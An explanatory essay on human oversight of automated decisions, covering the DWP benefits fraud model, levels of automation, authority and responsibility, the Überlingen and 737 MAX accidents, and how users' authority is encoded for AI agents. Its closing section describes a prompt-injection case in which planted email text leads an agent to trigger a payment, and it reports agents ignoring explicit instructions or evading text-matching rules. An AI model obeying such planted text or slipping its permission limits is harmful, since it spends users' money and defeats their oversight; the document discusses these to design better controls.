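# Human control of automated decisions: authority, its representation, and the choice between detailed and high-level control

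## Where a person can stand in an automated decision

In an automated decision, software makes or largely determines a choice with real-world effects, such as whether a bank lends, which patient a hospital sees first, or whether a benefit claim is paid. Some of these decisions run without anyone looking. In others, people write the rules, review doubtful cases, monitor the totals or hear complaints. Much of the early research on human control over such decisions came from engineers who worked on remotely operated machines. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have since joined them. These researchers study which of the people involved can change what happens, who has the right to, and who is answerable for the result.

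### A benefits office and its software

The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. In the year to March 2025, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, and it estimates that between nothing and £60 million of that was lost to fraud and error. To find fraudulent requests, it uses a classifier, a program trained on the outcomes of past advances to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official description from December 2025, high-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines them.

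People can act on this process at five points. The earliest is the choice of the rule. DWP once made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. It now concentrates its checks on the riskiest requests, and that decision determines what sort of claimant will face extra scrutiny before any claim arrives. The City of Amsterdam faced a similar choice. In a pilot from April to July 2023, it used software to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the label. According to internal documents that the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained, officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those they investigated.

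Someone also has to choose the score above which a classifier flags a case. The legal magazine Counsel reports that the DWP model flags claimants whose score passes a threshold. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so the shares in this example are invented. Out of 1.4 million requests, a threshold that flags one in twenty would send 70,000 to an employee, and one that flags one in ten would send 140,000. Moving the threshold changes what happens to tens of thousands of people at once, without anyone having looked at their cases.

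In the single case, the employee who receives a flagged request does not see its score or learn that the model sent it. DWP mixes in requests from a randomly chosen control group as a precaution against bias. It also uses this group as a baseline, and reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

Other staff monitor cases in aggregate. For DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), analysts compared how often the model flagged each group of claimants with how often employees refused the flagged requests. If the model flags a group more often but employees don't refuse a larger share of that group's flagged requests, the group faces extra checks without a matching amount of extra fraud. This was true of non-UK nationals. Some age groups fared worse because the model flagged them more often and employees refused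 a smaller share of their flagged requests. DWP judged the concerns minimal, kept the model running and decided to retrain it.

In that comparison, the analysts counted a flag as correct whenever an employee refused payment, so any mistake or prejudice among the employees affects the measure of accuracy. They also had enough data to test only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age. Outside bodies can also watch for problems. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors citizens' rights after Brexit, looked into the concerns about nationality and took no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

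Finally, a claimant whom DWP refuses can appeal or ask again. Appeals can correct only some of the errors, because nobody appeals against an advance they should not have received, and a claimant who was paid after a needless delay (the median is one extra day) has no refusal to contest.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's position in an automated decision refer to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A human is in the loop when no decision takes effect until a person acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Humans are out of the loop when nobody takes part in the decision or can stop it.

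The employee reviewing a flagged request is in the loop, since the claimant gets no advance until the employee decides. A supervisor who watched requests go through on a screen and could hold one back would be on the loop. The fairness analysts are also on the loop, though less directly, since they can prompt DWP to retrain the model but cannot recall payments already made.

An unflagged request is approved without anyone acting, unless another of DWP's fraud controls stops it, so humans are out of the loop for that request. DWP states that there is "no automated decision making" and that a person makes every payment decision, yet it also compares the flagged requests with others "approved automatically". These statements are consistent only if paying someone without examining the request does not count as a decision. Under the definition given at the start, it does count, because software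 largely determined the outcome.

### Ten levels and four functions

Three positions make a coarse measure, and engineers proposed a finer one early on. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles whose operators left part of the work to a computer. Their scale has ten levels, which later writers usually give in a shortened form along these lines:

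| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
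| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

No single level of automation describes the benefits office well. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a system can take over, each to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. At DWP the benefits system passes claim data to the model in real time, and the model turns the data into a probability, so gathering and analysis are almost wholly automated for the purpose of the risk score. Deciding is near level 1 for a flagged request, because the employee does not even see a suggestion, and near the top level for an unflagged one. Averaging the two would give about level 5, where a person approves the machine's suggestion, but no request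 is handled that way.

The same mixture occurs in surgery. Software can merge scans with live sensor data, classify the tissue and project the result into the surgeon's field of view, but nothing is cut until the surgeon acts. A single number for the whole process would not show that the surgeon relies heavily on software to see but still controls the action.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find a different fault in the scale. The person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, but the even numbering makes this look like one more increment. If the person leaves the desk, requests pile up at level 5, whereas at level 6 they all go through.

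Baum and Laux use that difference to redefine "in the loop" and "on the loop". A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop, however routine it has become. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them by default, but they could intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself. This role is corrective and works like a switch.

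A person's position depends on which process is being described. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route round traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route, but can at most adjust the braking settings beforehand. The DWP employee is likewise a gate for flagged requests. For advances as a whole, the employee is neither a gate nor a switch, because many payments go out without them but flagged requests wait until they act. A claim that there is a human in the loop therefore has to name the decision before anyone can check it.

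Switches also differ in when they work. Baum and Laux call correction synchronous if it can reach a decision before it takes effect, even if that means holding a batch of decisions overnight for review. Asynchronous correction comes afterwards and changes only later decisions, as the DWP fairness analysis does. Anticipatory correction consists of limits that people set in advance and can revise once they see how the system behaves. DWP's rule and threshold would qualify if officials keep them under review. An appeal doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it comes too late to stop the decision but still changes that decision, not only later ones.

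Someone can click "approve" on every case and oversee nothing. The click is enough to put them in the loop, because the decision cannot go through without it. Oversight in Baum and Laux's sense requires a person who is prepared for the task, can knowingly monitor the system, and can intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. An employee with a long queue and no information beyond the machine's suggestion is in the loop but cannot provide this oversight, even without automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence) or approval fatigue. A supervisor who handles few decisions but can inspect the system and halt it may protect people better. Baum and Laux read the European Union's AI Act as requiring that kind of capacity when it calls for effective oversight.

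DWP hides the model's score from the employee, who therefore cannot rubber-stamp it and has to judge the case independently. But an employee who does not know that a model sent the case cannot notice that the model keeps sending the wrong ones. DWP calls the human decision its ultimate safeguard. That may well be true for an individual claimant who is wrongly flagged, but a group that is flagged too often depends on the analysts for protection.

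Part of Baum and Laux's argument is true only by definition. They place oversight on the loop, so approving suggestions does not make someone an overseer, even if that person is careful and refuses bad ones. Most people would not use the word this way. Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles, and that the combination needs watching because somebody whose work keeps a process running may lack the distance to judge it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer further up, who looks at patterns across cases. That remedy seems sound whether or not one accepts the definition.

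### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

The benefits model performs one operation on each request and stops, but other software carries a task through many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button. The agent's user is the person or other agent that makes the initial request. Its autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement.

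On this account autonomy is a design choice, separate from what the agent is capable of. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a program that can only use a calculator run all day unsupervised. Feng and colleagues illustrate the choice by giving one agent the same task, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at five levels. They name each level after the user's role:

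- An **operator** does the planning, and the agent helps on request or offers suggestions, such as search terms when the user opens a browser.
- A **collaborator** divides the work with the agent, edits its plan directly and can take over its part at any time.
- A **consultant** gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over.
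- An **approver** steps in only when the agent meets a blocker, such as a login page or a consequential action that needs permission.
- An **observer** can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

An operator controls whether the agent acts at all, because it does nothing until the user invokes it or approves its suggestion. An observer can only end the work, not correct it. The approver's position is the hardest to judge. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will rubber-stamp requests, and they leave open how an agent can reliably determine which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The second problem may be worse, since even the most attentive approver cannot stop an action that never reaches them. Assigning an agent a single level can also mislead, because the same agent might treat its user as an approver for purchases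 and as an observer for web searches.

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A tester would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement round by round until it succeeds often enough. This is in tension with their premise that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its capability, but a developer may have built that same agent to ask permission at every step.

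The roles also cover only the user. If DWP delegated decisions on its advances to an agent, DWP would be the user, and the scheme would have no role for the claimant, who is affected by the decision and may appeal against it.

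## Authority and how it differs from control, ability and responsibility

A DWP employee who refuses an advance settles the matter for the time being. The claimant may appeal, but somebody else decides the appeal. Both have a recognised right, yet only the employee can determine the result. Engineers who study machines that share a task with people use four terms to keep such differences apart. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, define them for cars that do part of the driving:

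- **Ability** is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, tools and staff.
- **Authority** is what an actor may and may not do. The system's designer usually grants it in advance.
- **Control** is influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, the way the actor prefers.
- **Responsibility** is a duty that somebody assigns in advance to motivate the actor, and for which the actor is answerable afterwards.

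Authority has two levels in this scheme. Control authority is permission to carry out all or part of a task, and change authority is permission to alter how the task is divided between the person and the machine. A driver whose car steers itself on the motorway has given up much of the control but normally keeps the right to take it back.

Control also requires more than some influence. In the later chapter *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) set a threshold: an agent must have enough influence to make the situation go the way it prefers. For example, a passenger who shouts "brake!" influences the driver but does not control the car.

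### How the four should fit together

Ability makes control possible and authority makes it permissible, but the actor still has to act. Flemisch and colleagues want designers to keep the notions in this order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

An actor should have authority only over tasks it has the means to perform, and should be responsible only for what it has both the right and the means to do. It should exercise control only within its authority, and actors with more control should carry more of the responsibility. These rules put the amounts in order without measuring them. Courts may divide blame into percentages after a crash, but beforehand responsibility is usually divided in words, with the manufacturer responsible for the machine behaving correctly and the operator for using it correctly.

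Authority exceeds ability when a driver is allowed to override an emergency manoeuvre but cannot react before the emergency is over. HAVEit, a European research project that built highly automated cars and trucks, accepted this mismatch because the law required that drivers could always override the machine.

Ability can also exceed authority. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, describes Japanese cars that braked automatically when the driver was late to brake. Their designers had limited the system to softening collisions rather than avoiding them, amid official concern that drivers would otherwise stop watching the road.

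A passenger who grabs the steering wheel has control without authority. The opposite case is harder to notice. It can occur when the driver believes that the car is steering, but the car's software is in a mode that leaves steering to the driver, so neither steers even though both have permission to. HAVEit's designers guarded against this with an interlocked handover, in which the automation withdrew only after it detected a sign that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel or pressure on a pedal.

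People can be held responsible for an outcome without having authority or control over it, or the ability to change it. Suppose DWP held its reviewing employees responsible when the model flagged too many non-UK nationals. The employees cannot tell which requests came from the model and cannot change its threshold, so they could not notice the pattern or stop it. The safety researchers Woods, Cook and Dekker call this kind of position a double bind between responsibility and authority.

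The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to be blamed, despite having had little control over the failure. She calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, she argues, which protects the technological system at that person's expense.

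The ordering must also specify a time, though, because people can remain responsible after they lose the ability to act. Flemisch and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 chapter with a drunk driver who may be unable to avoid a crash when it comes, but whom we still blame for choosing to drink knowing that they would have to drive. The same reasoning applies to a designer who could have added a warning light or a manager who could have staffed a second desk, since both had the ability when it mattered. They can therefore be answerable even when it would be unfair to blame the operator.

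### Who holds authority, and over what

People outside the human–machine pair make most decisions about authority. They develop the machine before anyone uses it and evaluate it after something has gone wrong. Flemisch and colleagues call these people and their equipment the meta-system.

The designer of a lorry's automatic emergency braking system decides when the brakes may come on without the driver, and a regulator can restrict or forbid this. The haulage company decides whether to buy the system and how its drivers must use it. The driver may brake, steer and, in many designs, override the system. The people in the car ahead have no say, although the outcome may affect them most. In some other settings, the people affected do hold authority, as when a patient refuses an operation.

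The lorry has authority only in the sense that a designer gave it permission to apply the brakes and a regulator allowed this. It cannot be held accountable for the result, so Flemisch and colleagues assign its share of responsibility to the people and organisations behind it.

Different people often hold authority over a rule and authority over the individual cases it applies to. An employee of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is allowed to pay a claimant whom the model flagged, but not to change the threshold for the next claimant. Officials can change the threshold for everyone without overturning any refusals. This division works as long as each case has one decision-maker. When two people, or a person and a machine, can both give instructions in the same case, whoever holds authority over the rule has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

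### The case for final human authority

In aviation the traditional answer is that the human prevails. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. The human operator bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.
2. US regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority, so that the pilot can meet this responsibility.
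3. The human must therefore be in command.
4. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it.
5. To be involved, the pilot needs a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
6. Automated systems are fallible, so the pilot must be able to monitor them, and this is possible only if they normally behave predictably.
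7. Pilots are fallible too, so the automation must monitor them in turn, and each side needs to know what the other intends.

Billings also argues that a person should be on board because aircraft fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically in 1989. People can reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with earlier experience, which computers in 1991 could do only in narrow, well-understood domains. This premise is empirical, and it weakens wherever software becomes better than pilots at handling unforeseen events.

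The rest of the argument depends on its first step, which Billings treats as an axiom. If a manufacturer accepted responsibility for a manoeuvre, the same logic would support giving its machine authority over that manoeuvre. The argument also matches authority to responsibility without showing that the pilot has the ability to use that authority. Billings knew of this difficulty, and he accepts that automation has to perform tasks that are too time-critical for people. He notes that some new airliners already made it impossible for pilots to exceed certain limits, and asks whether pilots who feel protected will pay less attention to those limits.

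### When a person has too little time

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that the human should not always have final authority. They first consider a driver who fails to brake when the vehicle ahead slows sharply. The car can either sound a warning or brake by itself, and they calculate how often each would prevent an accident.

Let *u* be the probability that the system recognises a dangerous situation, *n* the probability that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning by braking. When the situation is dangerous and the driver is inactive:

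- a warning prevents the accident with probability *u* × *n* × *r*;
- automatic braking prevents it with probability *u* × *n*.

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, automatic braking does at least as well as the warning, and it does better whenever some drivers ignore the warning or react too late. This remains true when the sensors make mistakes. The formulas assume that the two kinds of detection fail independently, that the warning and the brakes work when the system triggers them, and that braking is enough to avoid the crash.

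False alarms complicate the comparison. If *f* is the probability that the system mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, both designs intervene needlessly with probability *f* × *n* when the driver is not braking. A needless warning annoys the driver and may make them distrust the system, but needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose *u* is 0.95, *n* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.7. In 1,000 dangerous situations with an inactive driver, warnings would prevent about 660 accidents and automatic braking about 940. Suppose also that *f* is one in a thousand and that drivers meet a million safe situations for every 1,000 dangerous ones. Either system would then intervene needlessly about 990 times. Automatic braking would prevent about 280 more accidents than warnings, but its needless interventions would be sudden stops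 in safe traffic instead of warnings. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the designs within each kind of situation. They prove that automatic braking is better in a real emergency, but whether it makes the roads safer overall also depends on how common emergencies are and how much harm a false stop does.

A system that waits longer can collect more information and raise fewer false alarms. Automatic brakes can wait longer than a warning can, because a warning must leave the driver time to react.

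The second case is a driver about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. Besides a warning, Inagaki and Sheridan consider two ways of resisting the driver. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. Soft protection makes the wheel stiffer, but a driver who is sure can still turn it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it works even if the driver doesn't give up the manoeuvre. All three designs are triggered by mistake equally often when the lane change is safe. In those cases a warning irritates the driver, soft protection makes the driver use more force, and hard protection prevents a reasonable manoeuvre.

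Errors are also harder to avoid here than in the braking case. A car can easily register a foot on the brake, but it has to infer the intention to change lanes from signs such as more frequent glances at the mirror. And drivers differ in how large a gap they think is safe, so no single threshold will suit them all.

Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments from 2007 and 2008 in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. They conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. The drivers seem to have objected to losing the decision itself, since the simulated system made no errors and so gave them no false interventions to react to during the test.

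### Known, bounded and reversible

Automatic braking and hard protection are hard to reconcile with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. One compromise is to let the machine take over only if the person knows about its authority, that authority has limits, and the person can take control back.

HAVEit's automation could impose a change of control in only a few situations, and otherwise could only propose one. It could hand control to the driver if road conditions exceeded its abilities or if the driver seemed drowsy or distracted. It could take more control for emergency braking, or when the driver did not react to escalating requests to take over. In the latter case, it brought the vehicle to a safe stop and kept it there until the driver resumed control.

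Guidelines from Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, summarised by Inagaki, require that the driver can override an assistance system while it is acting. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine take over on its own initiative while the driver keeps the power to take back control, as soft protection does. But Inagaki doubts that a driver could judge an emergency-braking system's performance and correct it within the few seconds it operates. An override offers little protection for actions that fast, so safety has to come mostly from the limits that designers and regulators set beforehand.

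### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground equipment and gives the two crews complementary instructions. It cannot move the aircraft's controls, so the pilots have to carry out what it advises. The report of the German accident investigators, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute:

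| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to conflicting traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend; the Tupolev crew has begun to descend, and the Boeing crew follows within seconds |
| 21:34:59 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
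| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller had authority over the airspace but lacked much of the ability he needed to control it. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, which management had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar without his knowledge. He had not read the directives about the work, which in any case did not explain how it would affect his equipment. The direct telephone lines were down for most of the eleven minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision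 but could not get through to warn him.

The BFU included the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS advice among the immediate causes. It also named the air navigation company's management and the contradictory international rules as systemic causes. An inquiry that blamed only the controller would have made him a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system he had limited control over.

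Either instruction might have prevented the collision if everyone had acted on it. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. But there was no clear, shared rule about which instruction took priority. The Tupolev operator's manual, in its description of TCAS, gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although the operator's regulations also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. Neither these documents nor those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave crews clear guidance on what to do when air traffic control and TCAS conflicted.

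The accident does not refute Billings. The pilot in command had final authority and used it, but several of the conditions for using it well were absent. The controller knew nothing of the TCAS instructions, and the Tupolev crew did not take into account that the Boeing had very probably received the opposite instruction. Still, putting a human in command helps little when a controller and a piece of equipment contradict each other and the pilot has half a minute to choose. The copilot who questioned the descent had understood the situation correctly, but he had no assigned function on that flight and nobody pursued his point.

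The case for giving TCAS priority differs from the one for automatic braking, because these pilots were neither inattentive nor slow. BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. TCAS deserved priority because it coordinated both aircraft, while the controller was directing only one. In October 2002 BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS instructions whatever a controller says, unless complying would be too dangerous. Code7700, an aviation website, reports in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first. Such a rule gives a machine authority over a controller's instruction, but the pilots still control the aircraft and keep a narrow right to refuse.

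### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, the machine also had control. Boeing had installed software called MCAS that could push the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched too steeply against the airflow. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

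Indonesia's investigators found in their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the MCAS software relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. Each time the pilots brought the nose back up, the software could push it down again. Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manuals or covered it in pilot training. The pilots were responsible for the flight and had full legal authority over it, but they did not know they were sharing control with the software.

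In principle, the pilots could take back control. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a crew with the same fault cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines about this procedure. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

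The crashes also show a limit of Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas, which give the chance of a false intervention in a single situation. A faulty sensor can trigger repeated false interventions, and each leaves the crew less height and time to recover.

The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the training. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate too steep an angle. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column. Pilots now learn about MCAS in training.

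## How a person's authority is written into a system

Boeing had to write limits into the MCAS software to restrict what it could do on the 737 MAX. People who delegate a task to software must also write down its limits, because the software acts on a recorded version of their authority, not on what they had in mind.

Suppose Leila is going to a conference in Lisbon and tells a software agent to book a flight and a hotel for 10 to 13 March, for no more than £600 in total. She doesn't mention that she would refuse a bed in a dormitory, might pay £610 for a much better flight, and would want the agent to stop if the organisers cancelled the conference. The authority recorded in the system may be wider than she meant, for example if her card accepts any payment up to its credit limit. It may be narrower, if a list of approved hotels leaves out the one beside the venue. It may also be out of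 date, if the organisers cancel after she has set everything up.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to use tools, describes a record that would close part of this gap. This "authorization envelope" sets out the permitted operations, the objects, the recipients, the time window, and how far the agent may pass the task on. Leila's might allow one return flight and one room for three nights, let only the airline and the hotel receive her passport details, expire on Friday evening, and let a helper program search but not pay. There is no widely adopted vocabulary for such a record, so in practice she has to use forms that each hold only some of this information.

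### Roles, rules and credentials

A role is a named bundle of permissions. If Leila's employer runs the agent, an administrator might make it a "travel booker" that can search, book and charge the company card. This keeps the agent out of the payroll records, but it also permits a trip to Tokyo, because a role covers a kind of work, not a particular task. The administrator can add conditions, such as a destination of Lisbon and a price below £600. These conditions are only as reliable as the facts the system checks them against. If the agent labels a purchase "conference travel", the check relies on the model it is supposed to restrain.

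Leila could also write rules that allow searches, deny cancellations and require the agent to ask before it pays. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, already work under similar rules. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, explain that these rules often fail because they match the text of a command and ignore its effect. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a short Python script from deleting the same file. A permitted command can also do something different when the agent changes its arguments. Similarly, Leila's rule against cancellations would not stop an agent from moving her flight to a week when she could not travel. A rule that limits the effect is harder to get around. Zhong and colleagues propose attaching rules to the files themselves, so that they apply whichever command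 the agent uses.

A delegated credential is a digital token that lets the agent use an account without knowing its password. Under OAuth, the most common standard for such tokens, each token has scopes, which name the kinds of action it permits. It usually has an expiry time too. Leila's token might let the agent read her calendar and create bookings until Friday evening, but not read her email. However, a scope like "create bookings" does not specify Lisbon, £600 or the number of bookings. Newer extensions to OAuth can include such details, but someone still has to translate her sentence into the format they use.

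An agent that passes part of its job to a helper should give the helper less authority than it has itself. For example, a helper that compares hotels needs a token that allows searches but not payments. Macaroons are a token design that lets any holder add restrictions to a token before passing it on.

Expiry times deal with staleness only roughly. If the agent books everything on Tuesday, the token still works until Friday. If the agent is waiting for a cheaper fare, the token may expire before the fare drops. Surapani and colleagues suggest also limiting the number of uses, ending the authority when the task ends, and checking again when circumstances change. They warn that frequent checks tire people, who then grant broad standing approval.

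### Ranking the instructions

When the agent runs on a language model, the model receives Leila's request as text, along with text from the travel company that runs the agent and from every web page the agent opens. The model needs a way to rank the instructions in this text. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company gives each instruction an authority level and trains its models to follow the higher-level one when two conflict. The levels of this "chain of command" are, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers cannot override root-level rules, but the *Model Spec* (2025) also contains defaults that they can change.

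Suppose the travel company, as the developer, allows only refundable fares and Leila asks for the cheapest flight. The model should book the cheapest refundable one. If a hotel's web page includes a claim that the guest has already approved the premium suite, the model should treat the claim as doubtful information, because text from a tool has no authority by default.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Anthropic wants Claude to trust them roughly in that order, but the order is not strict. An operator may restrict what Claude does for a user but may not turn it against that user's basic interests.

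Such a ranking makes obedience more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Among the 290 reports of file damage and related flaws that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model ignored an explicit instruction in 38. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text when the software shortened a long session. Leila's budget could be lost in the same way, leaving the agent with no limit, but a spending cap enforced by her bank would still apply. Surapani and colleagues therefore want separate software to check each action before it happens, with the model's training as a first filter.

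### One purchase or a class of purchases

Online payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, replaces that click with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, is taking over AP2's development. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, offers two modes.

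If Leila is present, she approves one finished purchase:

1. The agent chooses a £340 flight, and the airline signs the final checkout.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on conventional code and not on a language model, shows her the flight and the price.
3. She confirms, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs one mandate for the checkout and one for the payment, both tied to that exact checkout.
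4. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate, and the airline checks the checkout mandate. Signed receipts record the outcome.

If the airline changes the price afterwards, the new checkout no longer matches what she signed.

If the user wants to be absent when the purchase is made, she signs "open" mandates that contain conditions instead of a finished purchase. These might authorise her agent, until Friday, to buy a return flight to Lisbon on her dates for at most £350. When the agent finds a suitable fare, it signs the purchase with its own key, and the airline and the card company check the purchase against her conditions. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must repeat back its understanding of her request before she signs, and a merchant who is unsure can refuse to proceed until she returns and confirms.

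Open mandates save her from waiting up for a fare, but the agent must then rely on her conditions instead of her judgement. Even her £600 budget is hard to express. If she signs one mandate for the flight and one for the hotel, each capped at £600, the agent could spend £1,200. If she caps the flight at £350 and the hotel at £250, the total is safe, but the agent must turn down a £380 flight and a £200 room, which together cost less than £600. A single cap across both purchases would fit better, but someone would have to add up the payments, and the airline and the hotel each see only their own.

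Another danger is that an agent could use the same mandate repeatedly. AP2 forbids a shopping agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. The agent might ignore this rule, since the specification elsewhere calls it a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates also need to look for duplicates.

### Withdrawal and records

The forms also differ in how Leila can take her authority back and in what they leave behind for a later dispute:

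| Form | How she withdraws it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An administrator removes the role | Which account acted, but often not for which task |
| Allow and deny rules | She edits them, with effect from the next action | The rules, and a log if the software keeps one |
| Delegated credential | She revokes it with the service that issued it, or it expires | The scopes, and the calls the agent made with the token |
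| Instruction to a model | She sends a new message, which the model may or may not follow | The conversation |
| Signed mandate | It expires; until then she can ask for her card to be blocked | Signed mandates and receipts |

Withdrawing an agent's authority stops further actions but doesn't refund a ticket the agent has already bought. The withdrawal can also take time to reach everyone involved. Surapani and colleagues include among the unsolved problems how quickly one company learns that another has revoked an agent's credentials.

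Signed mandates make the best evidence because nobody can alter them later without being detected. They prove what Leila signed, which may differ from what she meant. If her conditions left out the arrival time and the agent booked a flight that landed at 3 a.m., the record would show a properly authorised purchase. AP2 also lets trusted agent providers sign in place of users, and the evidence is then only as reliable as the provider's account of what the user wanted. The specification leaves dispute handling to others.

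### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of a file in that directory that held billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler could, because of the permission it had received for keeping statistics. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it uses authority it received for one purpose to serve another.

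Agents can be confused by anything they read. Surapani and colleagues trace a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance helper without mentioning that the agent's own job was only to read, and the helper calls a payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

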